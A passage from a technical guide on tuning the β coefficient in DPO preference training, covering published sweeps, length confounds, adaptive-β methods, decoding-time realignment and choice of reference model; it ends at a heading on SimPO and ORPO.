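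A small difference in quality is a poor reason to accept a large divergence. Suppose the best checkpoint wins 59% of comparisons at 40 nats and another wins 58% at 12 nats. On 500 prompts the standard error of each win rate is 2.2 points, so the one-point difference could easily be noise, and the checkpoint at 12 nats is less likely to have lost abilities that the test doesn't cover. A simple rule is to take the checkpoint with the smallest divergence whose quality is within one standard error of the best.

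Neither the loss nor the preference margin can replace this plot. Loss values aren't comparable across β, and the loss is a poor guide to win rate. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the average margin Δ fell as β rose from 0.01 to 0.3, while βΔ, which TRL logs as the margin, rose. Choosing the largest Δ would therefore favour the model that had moved most on the training pairs, and choosing the largest logged margin the one that had moved least, regardless of quality.

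A sweep may favour too little regularisation if the same judge is used for labelling and evaluation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied λ, the KL coefficient, in PPO training. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped considerably as λ shrank, yet the AlpacaEval score was highest at the smallest λ. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval. The remedy is to add tests that don't depend on the shared judge, such as mathematics problems with known answers or human ratings of a sample.

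### A sweep on Mistral-7B and Tülu 2

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a sweep that shows how to weigh a high score against the risk of collapse. They trained supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B (the latter called Tülu-2-7B) for three epochs on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4. They later repeated the sweep on Qwen2-1.5B. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Pair accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

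| β | Mistral-7B score | Tülu-2-7B score | Qwen2-1.5B score | Mistral-7B pair accuracy | Tülu-2-7B pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 5.52 | 76.6% | 75.0% |

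Qwen2-1.5B also produced degenerate output at β = 0.001.

Mistral-7B scored highest at 0.01 and Tülu-2-7B at 0.02. Mistral-7B's score at 0.01 was only 0.19 points higher than at 0.02, which is no evidence that 0.01 is better. With 804 test prompts, a score near 16% has a standard error of about 1.3 points if each comparison counts as a win or a loss.

For both models, a β of 0.02 is a better choice than 0.01. Halving β from 0.01 lowers Mistral-7B's score by 3.9 points, whereas halving it from 0.02 does not lower the score. A new dataset, a different learning rate or longer training could easily shift the whole curve of score against β by a factor of two, and 0.02 leaves room for that. For Tülu-2-7B, 0.02 has the highest score, but 0.01 makes the model worse than it was before DPO. A cautious team might therefore prefer 0.05 for Tülu-2-7B, although it scores half a point lower.

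Each model's gain from lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 is also uncertain. Mistral-7B gained 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 if the two tests are independent. The other two models each gained 1.1 points, which strengthens the case for 0.02.

Pair accuracy would have been a bad guide. For Mistral-7B it was highest at 0.005, where the score was lowest. The Tülu-2-7B model that produced degenerate text still ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly, because ranking two existing responses does not test whether a model can write coherent text.

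The sweep also has weaknesses that a new one should avoid. Liu and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its validation loss, so the results for different β may come from different amounts of training. They do not report repeating runs with different seeds or tuning the learning rate separately for each β, and they did not plot the scores against KL. GPT-4 both scored the training data and judged the test outputs, and this overlap may favour small values of β.

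The models are also old, but newer results are similar. Kruzhilov's Qwen3-4B did better at β = 0.02 than at 0.01, though at a different learning rate, and Olmo 3's setting amounts to a similar value for 300-token responses. A β of 0.02 is therefore worth including in any grid for answers of a few hundred tokens.

### A denser sweep with separate tests of reasoning

One score for general quality can hide the loss of a particular ability. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for such losses in Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, training each at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. The tests consisted of 14 fixed questions, called probes: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on output format, and two each on negation and resistance to false claims. The score for a probe is the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive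 score means that the model favours the right answer. Some of the results for Mistral-7B were:

| β | Logic | Format | Negation | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | +4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | +3.59 | 3.1 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | +3.75 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | +3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | +3.83 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 | +3.66 | 5.3 |
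| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | +3.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | +3.48 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | −1.24 | +2.02 | 8.3 |

The logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. The scores are too small and noisy to support Pollanen's comparison of this change to a phase transition in physics. At β = 0.01, the three logic probes scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so small shifts in these large, opposing values could flip the sign of their average. The main sweep used a single seed, and five seeds at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of 0.13, about as large as the positive scores. Pollanen also trained five seeds at β = 0.01 for another test. They averaged +0.29, which supports a positive score near 0.01 but doesn't establish exactly where the positive range begins and ends.

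The preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of β in LLaMA-2-7B, and +0.27 in Mistral-7B. Correlation doesn't measure how far the scores moved, and Pollanen describes LLaMA-2-7B's logic score as frozen. Any two quantities that drift steadily with β will also be strongly correlated. The result is still a counterexample to picking the run with the largest margin, which in LLaMA-2-7B would have had one of the lowest logic scores.

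Pollanen's most practical conclusion is that training at a higher β does damage that a later reduction can't undo. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B either for 200 steps at β = 0.01 or for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01, with five seeds each. The average logic score was +0.29 on the first schedule and −0.12 on the second, and the format score also fell, from −0.76 to −1.02. All five seeds moved in the same direction. But the second schedule has twice as many training steps, and the experiment has no control run of 400 steps at 0.01, so longer training alone might explain the lower scores.

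Each run used only 200 steps with a batch size of 4, or 800 pairs, on base models without prior supervised fine-tuning. The sweep by Liu and colleagues used about 6,000 steps with batches of 32. After only 200 steps, β can have a different effect than it does at the end of a full run. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, which is the reverse of the standard interpretation.

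The paper's results do not support one of its warnings. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02. Pollanen calls the logic scores at that setting strongly negative, but their reported average is −0.02.

Pollanen advises running at least three seeds near any peak and testing abilities separately. This advice is sounder than the evidence for sharp transitions, but a few probes per ability are not enough. With a few hundred questions on each ability, a team could tell a real loss from an odd result on one question.

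### Response length as a confounder

Changing β often changes answer length, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Park and colleagues trained models at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on TL;DR, and sampled 256 answers from each. Smaller values gave longer answers. Preferred responses in the two datasets were only 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones on average, but DPO without a length correction produced answers about twice as long as those in the data.

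The end-of-sequence token, which stops a response, helps to explain this. Liu and colleagues found that its log-probability fell more during DPO than that of any other common token, and that the drop was larger at smaller β. Their best Mistral-7B model, at β = 0.01, wrote 359 tokens on average, compared with 205 before DPO. An average drop of 10 nats would make the end-of-sequence token about 22,000 times less likely, and a model that rarely produces it tends to ramble or repeat itself.

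Checking the implicit reward on held-out pairs won't reveal length bias. Park and colleagues found little correlation between length and implicit reward on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers from the trained models.

To separate length from quality, they added a correction to the loss:

−log σ(βΔ + α(n_w − n_l))

Here n_w and n_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. At α = 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 inside the sigmoid, so the length difference accounts for part of the preference and the loss changes the model less. With this correction, models trained at smaller β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5, but their KL divergences were significantly higher. Their win rates were also higher, by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries.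 Length therefore accounts for only part of the divergence that a smaller β produces.

Answer length also directly affects the KL divergence per sequence. In the experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, the best DPO model had a divergence of 55 nats and wrote about 120 tokens per answer. The best model with the length-normalised loss had a 26% lower divergence, but its answers were also 16% shorter, so its divergence per token was only about 12% lower. For SimPO, the divergence was 21% lower and the answers were 23% shorter, so the divergence per token was slightly higher than DPO's. A team should report divergence both per sequence and per token when its models write answers of different lengths.

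The choice of score can change which β looks best. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) tested a DPO variant, SamPO, at several values of β. The ordinary AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at β = 0.3, while the length-corrected score fell steadily as β rose. The scores varied only slightly across random seeds, so noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

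Matching the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair may not keep a model's answers short. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), the two had comparable lengths, yet the trained models still wrote longer answers. The paper suggests this happened because the data contained too many pairs in which both responses were long. Average length should therefore be reported with every win rate, even when the paired responses seem balanced in length.

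### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays near 0.693 and KL stays near zero | The learning rate is too low; β is in the dead zone under SGD; Adam's ε is too large; the code updates the reference along with the model | Try to overfit ten pairs; raise the learning rate tenfold; confirm that the reference weights stay fixed |
| The loss stays near 0.693 but KL rises | β is very small for this loss, for example 0.1 with a length-normalised loss | Find out whether the code sums or averages; compute Δ in nats |
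| The margin rises while quality falls | Over-optimisation; probability is moving to unlabelled responses; the model is learning length or another simple feature | Plot quality against KL; test earlier checkpoints; try a larger β or fresh pairs from the current model |
| The model repeats itself or never stops | β is too small or the learning rate too high; the end-of-sequence token has become very unlikely | Count answers that reach the length limit; compare the end-of-sequence probability with the reference; return to an earlier checkpoint |
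| Answers keep getting longer | The labels or the judge favour length; small β lets the bias grow | Use a length-corrected score; compare answers of similar length; add a length term to the loss |
| Seeds disagree | There are too few test prompts; β is close to a collapse; the learning rate makes training unstable | Compare the spread between seeds with the standard error; add prompts; repeat with a larger β or a lower learning rate |
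| The KL estimate is negative or jumps between checkpoints | There are too few samples; the estimator is noisy; the responses come from the dataset | Use the Rao–Blackwellised estimate; sample from the trained model at temperature 1; add prompts |

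## Scales that vary during training, and adjustment afterwards

A sweep finds one β for a whole dataset, but preference pairs differ. Some are mislabelled, some compare a right answer with a wrong one, and others compare two good answers. The stakes also vary, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a clumsy sentence. Several methods therefore vary β between batches or pairs. Another approach trains at one β and adjusts the finished model during generation.

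### Three reasons to vary β

The derivation of DPO directly supports only the first reason, label noise. Since β = λ/s, pairs with noisier labels should get a smaller β. The uncertainty-normalised margins of Khorasani and colleagues are consistent with this, because dividing a pair's margin by an uncertainty u has the same effect as giving it β/u. However, this requires an estimate of u for every pair, and a single label gives no information about u.

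If each pair had many labels, a single β would be enough for both large and small gaps in quality, because annotators would agree more often on the larger gaps and the loss would fit larger margins to them. With one label per pair, the loss can't distinguish a huge gap from a tiny one. The importance of a pair is a judgement about which errors to fix first, and it plays no part in the derivation.

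Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, tested whether the best β depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. They used the original pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and a second version with larger gaps, in which responses from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B replaced the rejected ones. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a larger β helped on the altered pairs. However, all the new rejected responses came from one small model, so training could separate them from the preferred responses by that model's writing habits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the best β depends on the data, but weaker evidence that the size of the gap is the cause.

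### When a larger β means a larger update

The pull of a pair on the model is proportional to the slope of its loss, βσ(−βΔ). Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

βΔ · σ(βΔ) = 1

with the solution βΔ ≈ 1.28, where the model gives the label a probability of 78%. Below that point, a slightly larger β strengthens the pair's pull. Above it, a slightly larger β weakens the pull. At β = 0.1 the changeover comes at a margin of about 13 nats.

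A rule that changes β for individual pairs therefore also changes how much the model learns from each, even under Adam.

### β-DPO: one value per batch

Wu and colleagues start from a base value β₀, usually 0.1, and adjust it for every batch:

1. Compute each pair's implicit reward gap, M = β₀Δ.
2. Update a running average M₀ and a running standard deviation of these gaps, keeping 90% of the old value each time.
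3. Keep 80% of the batch, drawn at random, with pairs near M₀ the most likely to stay. The sampling weights follow a normal curve centred on M₀.
4. Set β = [1 + α · (average M in the batch − M₀)] · β₀.
5. Take an ordinary DPO step with this β.

Suppose M₀ = 1, the standard deviation is 1, the batch average is 1.5 and α = 0.6. A pair with a margin of 30 nats has M = 3, which is two standard deviations above M₀, so its sampling weight is 14% of the weight of a pair at M₀. If the pair is sampled, the batch's β is (1 + 0.6 × 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.13. The slope of the pair's loss then falls from 0.0047 to 0.0026, while the slope for a pair with zero margin in the same batch rises from 0.05 to 0.065.

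Applying the formula to each pair separately would give the 30-nat pair a β of 0.22 and a slope of only 0.0003. A pair with a margin of −10 nats would get a β of −0.02, and a negative β trains the model to prefer the rejected response. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that the batch formula can also produce a negative β.

On a mixture with 40% altered pairs, the per-pair rule had a win rate of 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for a fixed β and 34.9% for the batch rule. Wu and colleagues attribute the per-pair rule's poor result to outliers, which get extreme values of β. Negative values of β could be part of the reason, unless the code prevents them. It may well do so, because a run with M₀ fixed at 10 reached 56.8%, almost as good as the 57.1% with a running average. With α = 0.6, the formula would have given that run a negative β from the first step.

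For Pythia-2.8B on the dialogues, the win rate was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with the varying β alone, 53.4% with filtering alone and 57.1% with both. In the 410-million-parameter model, filtering helped more than the varying β, so it is worth testing whether filtering alone is enough before adopting the whole method.

### ε-DPO: a small perturbation for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose β by asking whether a model trained at a slightly different β would separate a given pair better. Training such models is out of the question, so they estimate them by mixing logits, the scores that a language model turns into next-token probabilities. If f denotes the logits of the model in training and f_ref those of the reference, the mixture is

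f_ref + k · (f − f_ref)

Setting k = 1 + ε approximates a model trained at β/(1 + ε), and k = 1 − ε one trained at β/(1 − ε). The method computes log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) under both mixtures and the current model. A pair gets the lower β if this difference grows steadily as β falls, the higher β if it grows steadily as β rises, and otherwise keeps the current β. The average of these β values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

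For small ε, calculus reduces the test to a comparison. Let K_w be the sum, over the positions of the preferred response, of the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and K_l the same sum for the rejected response. Raising k changes the difference in log-probability at a rate of

Δ − (K_w − K_l)

Suppose β = 0.01, ε = 0.01, Δ = 12 nats, K_w = 20 and K_l = 5. The rate is 12 − (20 − 5) = −3, so a lower β would separate the pair slightly less well, and β rises to 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. If K_w and K_l were equal, the rate would be 12 and β would fall to 0.0099.

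Length affects this test, because K is a sum over tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a question about sore gums, the preferred answer is a long paragraph and the rejected one is two short sentences. The example's β goes up even though its implicit reward margin is 30.4.

Lee and colleagues find that pairs whose β rises have smaller margins, on average, than pairs whose β falls. β-DPO's formula does the opposite, giving a lower β to pairs with small margins. A higher β gives a pair the model is unsure about more influence on training, so ε-DPO concentrates learning on confusing pairs. Whether that is wise depends on whether those pairs are hard or mislabelled, and the two look much the same.

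Each step changes β by at most about 1%, but the changes accumulate. If 60% of the pairs in every batch lower β and 40% raise it, β falls by about 0.2% per step. After 470 steps, roughly one pass through UltraFeedback in batches of 128, it would be at 41% of its starting value. Nothing in the rule returns β to its starting value, so users should log β and report its final value.

ε-DPO needs no extra passes through either model, because DPO already computes both sets of logits. But storing the reference model's results in advance is much harder, because ε-DPO needs a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position, whereas ordinary DPO needs only two numbers per pair. For two 300-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about 150 megabytes per pair.

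On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.3% for DPO. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 35.6% and 26.8%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, ε-DPO did no better than DPO with Llama. A more controlled test used Gemma-2-2B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with four starting values of β and the same learning rate for every method. ε-DPO's best win rate in this test was higher than DPO's.

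### Weights from a reward model

Rho's method, MADPO, leaves β alone and changes each pair's weight. It first trains a reward model on the same preference data. Let h be the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. A coefficient c then depends on the size of h:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + ((c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)) · e^(q(|h| − τ)))

It is close to c_max for small gaps, exactly 1 at |h| = τ, and close to c_min for large ones. The setting q controls how sharp the change is. The loss is −w · log σ(βΔ), with

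w = σ(c · h)/σ(h) if h > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise

The aim is to amplify hard pairs and damp easy ones. With c_max = 4 and τ = 7, which Rho uses in a stress test, and with c_min = 0 and q = 1 for illustration, the weights are:

| Reward model's gap h | Coefficient c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 3.97 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 3.97 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 3.79 | 0.0002 |
| −7 or below | – | 1 |

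The amplification is modest, and the damping is weak too, since w never falls below one half when h is positive. The largest change is for pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response slightly higher, which get almost no weight in the loss. Much of MADPO's success may therefore come from removing doubtful labels.

According to Rho's theory, the weights change the best margin, but the proof averages over both possible labels for a pair. With a single label, the best margin is infinite for any positive weight, so the weight affects only how fast the margin grows.

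Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the trained models' summaries in pairs, with each pair judged in both orders. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Removing the damping had little effect except at temperature zero, where the full method led the undamped version by 5 points. Rho does not claim that the result carries over to other tasks or model families.

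### Values assigned in advance by language models

In SP²DPO, other language models read each pair before training and rate how large the difference is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The formula is

β = 0.03 + 0.27 · (size × confidence)

He and colleagues use three annotator models with three prompts each, take the median over prompts and average the resulting values of β over the annotators. A pair in which one answer gets the direction of the pH scale wrong receives a β of 0.29, while a pair of polite refusals to show a picture of a dog receives 0.059. The confidence term is consistent with β = λ/s, since less certain labels get a smaller β. The annotators also label the type of error, such as safety or style, but the formula does not use it.

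The schedule is easy to inspect and adds nothing to training time, but it takes nine queries per pair, or about 540,000 for the 59,960 pairs in the experiment. The results on AlpacaEval 2 are length-controlled win rates in percent:

| Model | Best fixed β | Random β per pair | Standard SP²DPO | Best SP²DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
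| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The standard version beat random values on all three models where the paper reports both, so the ratings probably carry some useful information. However, the standard version did not beat a tuned fixed β on any of them. He et al. used the benchmark itself to choose the best of at least nine versions for each model, so a gain of 1.07 points is not convincing, especially since a score near 41% on about 800 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

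### Whether the fixed-β runs had a fair chance

A fixed-β run and an adaptive run can differ in update size as well as in β, so a fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each run.

| Source | What gets the larger β or weight | Added settings | Reported gain over fixed β | Learning rate of the fixed-β runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Batches with large implicit reward gaps | α, momentum, share of pairs kept | 4.0 to 5.9 points on dialogues | One default, 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
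| Lee and colleagues | Pairs that a higher β would separate better | ε | 6.1 and 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Scores copied from the SimPO paper; four rates tried for ε-DPO |
| Rho | Pairs with small reward gaps | c_min, c_max, τ, q and a reward model | 31 to 35 points, wins minus losses | One rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| He and colleagues | Pairs with large, certain differences | Two bounds, annotators, prompts | −1.3 to 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Shared schedule |

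None of these papers reports tuning the learning rate separately for each fixed β. This matters because scores for the DPO baseline differ between papers. Wu and colleagues report 21.0% for ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 23.6% for β-DPO, with settings they describe as consistent with the SimPO paper. Lee and colleagues copy a DPO score of 26.8% from the SimPO paper, higher than both of Wu and colleagues' scores.

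Two of the comparisons have further problems. In the SP²DPO comparison, He and colleagues tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and two of the four models did best at 0.1, the lowest value tried, while the adaptive schedule could go down to 0.03. For Gemma, which showed the largest gain, gradient accumulation also made the SP²DPO batches twice as large as the DPO ones. Rho sets Adam's stabilising constant to 10⁻⁵, a thousand times PyTorch's default, so Adam may not have fully cancelled β's effect on step size, and plain DPO at β = 0.01 may have taken smaller steps.

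Two extra runs would make such results much easier to interpret. One shuffles the same values of β among the pairs at random, to test whether the assignment matters. The other divides each pair's loss by its own β, so every pair starts with the same slope. If the gain disappears in the second run, the rule was mainly reweighting the pairs, and a simple loss weight might work as well. Until someone reports these controls, a well-tuned fixed β with a matching learning rate is the better first choice.

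### Changing β after training

A team that has already trained a model can approximate other values of β without training again. At the optimum, the ratio π/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/λ). Raising this ratio to the power k gives exp(kr/λ), which is the factor for a penalty of λ/k. With the annotators' noise fixed, dividing λ by k also divides β by k. The optimum for β/k is therefore

π_k(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · (π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))^k / Z_k(x)

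where Z_k(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. k = 0 gives the reference and k = 1 the trained model. Values between them act like a larger β, and values above 1 like a smaller one.

The three responses from the earlier reward–divergence frontier example had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and optimal probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 at λ = 1. For k = 2, the weights are 0.179²/0.5 = 0.064, 0.292²/0.3 = 0.284 and 0.529²/0.2 = 1.399. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, which is exactly the optimum for λ = 0.5.

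Nobody can compute Z_k(x) over all possible texts, so *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applies the formula to one token at a time. This amounts to sampling from the logit mixture f_ref + k · (f − f_ref), which ε-DPO also uses. Lee and colleagues restate the result with a proof and use it only for k very close to 1.

Both models have to process every token, so generation takes about twice the computation, and twice the memory if the models share no weights. With LoRA, the reference is often the same network with the added matrices switched off, so the extra memory is small. For regular use, a team can search for a better β with little computation by generating answers at k = 0.5, 1 and 2 and measuring quality and divergence, then retrain at β/k for the best k. Because k = 0 gives exactly the reference model, mixing can also restore abilities that further training at another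 β might not.

### Where token-by-token mixing fails

The token-by-token version does not account for what follows each token. Suppose a response begins with A or B. A can lead to either a good ending with reward 3 or a poor one with reward 0, while B always earns 1. The trained model is the exact optimum for λ = 1.

| | A, good ending | A, poor ending | B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
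| Reference | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Trained model | 36% | 16% | 48% | 1.55 |
| k = 0.5, exact | 15% | 30% | 55% | 1.00 |
| k = 0.5, token by token | 17% | 34% | 49% | 1.00 |
| k = 2, exact | 83% | 2% | 15% | 2.64 |
| k = 2, token by token | 52% | 1% | 47% | 2.03 |

Training raised the probability of starting with A only from 50% to 52%, so mixing at k = 2 also changes it very little. But at k = 2 the good ending almost always follows A, which makes A a much better start than before. The exact formula accounts for this. In this example the error is small when mixing towards the reference and large when extrapolating beyond the trained model.

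The formula also assumes that the trained model is the optimum for its β. With one label per pair, the margins depend on how long training lasted, so setting k = 2 may not give a model like one trained at half the β. Lee and colleagues suspect a related problem early in training, when the current model is still a poor estimate of the optimum. In their runs, larger values of ε tended to give lower scores at that stage.

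Extrapolation can also greatly increase the probability of rare tokens. Suppose training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and left the other tokens almost unchanged. At k = 2 its weight is 0.001²/0.000001 = 1, about as much as all the others combined, so the mixture would produce it about half the time. If the increase was an accident of training, the text stops making sense at that point. Sampling only from tokens with a probability of at least 1% under the trained model would exclude this one, but would also exclude rare tokens that belong there.

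## Choosing the reference model, or training without one

β multiplies a change measured from one particular model, so replacing that model changes what a given β does. Practitioners have four options: the model where training starts, a stronger model, a reference that moves during training, or no reference at all.

Call a model's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one its gap on that pair. The margin Δ is then the trained model's gap minus the reference's gap. A pair saturates at about Δ = 5/β, and to get there training has to raise the gap by

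5/β + (reference's gap − starting model's gap)

The second term is zero when the starting model is also the reference, and otherwise it is a fixed amount that β doesn't affect. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred response a log-probability 30 nats lower than the rejected one, while a stronger model gives it one 10 nats higher.

| Reference | Movement to saturation at β = 0.1 | Movement to saturation at β = 1 |
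|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 nats | 5 nats |
| Stronger model | 90 nats | 45 nats |

At β = 1, training hardly changes the model when the reference is the starting model. When the reference is the stronger model, training at the same β moves the model's ranking of the pair to the stronger model's ranking and only 5 nats beyond it.

### The starting model

The reference is usually the starting model, because every pair then begins at Δ = 0 with the same weight, and the divergence from the reference measures only the change made by training.

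The reference model also anchors training to its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues, who ran the β sweep on Mistral-7B and Tülu 2, found that Mistral-7B gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of held-out pairs before DPO and 49.5% after DPO at β = 0.1, although its implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly. Lowering β to 0.005 raised the share from 49.5% to 70.4%, but by then the model's answers had become worse.

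### A stronger model

Liu and colleagues also trained both models against two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On their own, these score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2, with the length correction. The trained models scored:

| β | Mistral-7B, Mistral reference | Mistral-7B, Llama 3 reference | Tülu-2-7B, Mistral reference | Tülu-2-7B, Llama 3 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
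| 10 | 18.74 | 13.29 | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 9.59 | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 | 10.99 | Degenerate output | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | 15.37 | Degenerate output | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | 11.70 | Degenerate output | 3.29 |
| Best with itself as reference | 16.25 | 16.25 | 10.46 | 10.46 |

A stronger reference helped only when it resembled the model in training. Mistral-7B gained 4 points with a reference built on the same base model. Tülu 2, a descendant of Llama 2, gained 0.7 points with Llama 3 as the reference. With the Mistral reference, it scored lower than it had before DPO. The best β in both successful cases was 1, at least fifty times the best value when the starting model was the reference. This fits the formula above, because a large β keeps the model close to a stronger reference.

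The formula also suggests why the reference model should resemble the model being trained. The difference between the two models' gaps reflects wording preferences as well as response quality. If the models are related, their wording preferences largely cancel out. If they are unrelated, these preferences shift the difference for each pair of responses by an arbitrary amount, which changing β cannot correct. A shared token vocabulary seems less important, since Tülu 2 and Llama 3 split text differently and DPO needs only the probabilities of whole responses.

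Four combinations are weak evidence for a rule about resemblance, and Tülu's gain is smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 points. The best Mistral-7B run did not outperform its own reference, a model of the same size. A team that can deploy that reference may have little reason to train the weaker model.

### A reference that moves during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) updates the reference model in one of two ways. A hard update copies the trained model's weights into the reference after every fixed number of steps. A soft update changes the reference after every step, setting its weights to α times the trained model's weights plus 1 − α times the old reference's weights.

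After a hard update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ returns to zero for every pair. The loss on saturated pairs regains its initial slope, and those pairs influence training again. The update resets the policy's distance from the current reference to zero but doesn't change its distance from the original model.

The exact optimum shows how fast the total can grow. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ), so k rounds with the same rewards give

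π_k(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / λ)

where π_0 is the original model. This is the optimum of a single round at λ/k. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and λ = 0.5, each round ends 2 nats from its own reference. After five rounds the model is 50 nats from the original, because the divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds. IPO's finite target margin also applies afresh to each round, so it no longer limits the total.

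In this idealised picture, a moving reference achieves nothing that a smaller β couldn't. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead argue for it based on what happens during training. As pairs saturate, the loss flattens, and if the model has started to make both labelled responses less likely, the gradient may be too weak to reverse the trend. They argue that resetting the reference restores the curvature. In a small tree of choices from earlier work on over-optimisation, ordinary DPO moved probability to paths outside the dataset, while both kinds of reference update raised the probability of the preferred path.

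Their most useful experiment compares models at the same divergence. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, Pythia-2.8B with a moving reference at β = 0.03 ended as far from the original model as ordinary DPO at β = 0.01, but GPT-4 rated its answers higher, and both the preferred and the rejected responses kept more of their probability. The ratings covered only 150 prompts, but they suggest that a moving reference has a benefit beyond letting the model move further from the original.

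The headline gains are larger but harder to interpret, because the scores for ordinary DPO come from another paper and Gorbatovski and colleagues compared update settings on the same benchmark they used to report results. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, hard updates every 32 steps raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.2 with ordinary DPO to 27.7. With the instruction-tuned version, the score rose from 40.3 to 42.8. Soft updates with α = 0.1 or 0.2 scored below ordinary DPO.

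For the TL;DR summaries, the preferred interval between reference updates was 512 steps. Under the listed settings, one epoch takes about 573 steps, so the reference model changed only once, after the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak. That single late update seems unlikely to explain much of the reported improvement.

Updating the reference model too often removes the restraint. At α = 0.6 the reference trails the model by less than one step on average, so margins stay near zero and pairs barely saturate. The length of the run and the learning rate then largely determine how far the model moves. Training became unstable at α = 0.9 and with hard updates more often than every 16 steps. On the dialogues, the model trained with updates every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO in 51% of comparisons and won 30%.

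A team that uses a moving reference should keep a copy of the original model and measure KL divergence from it. The logged margins reset each time the reference changes, so they can stay small throughout a run even if the final model is very far from the original.

### SimPO and ORPO

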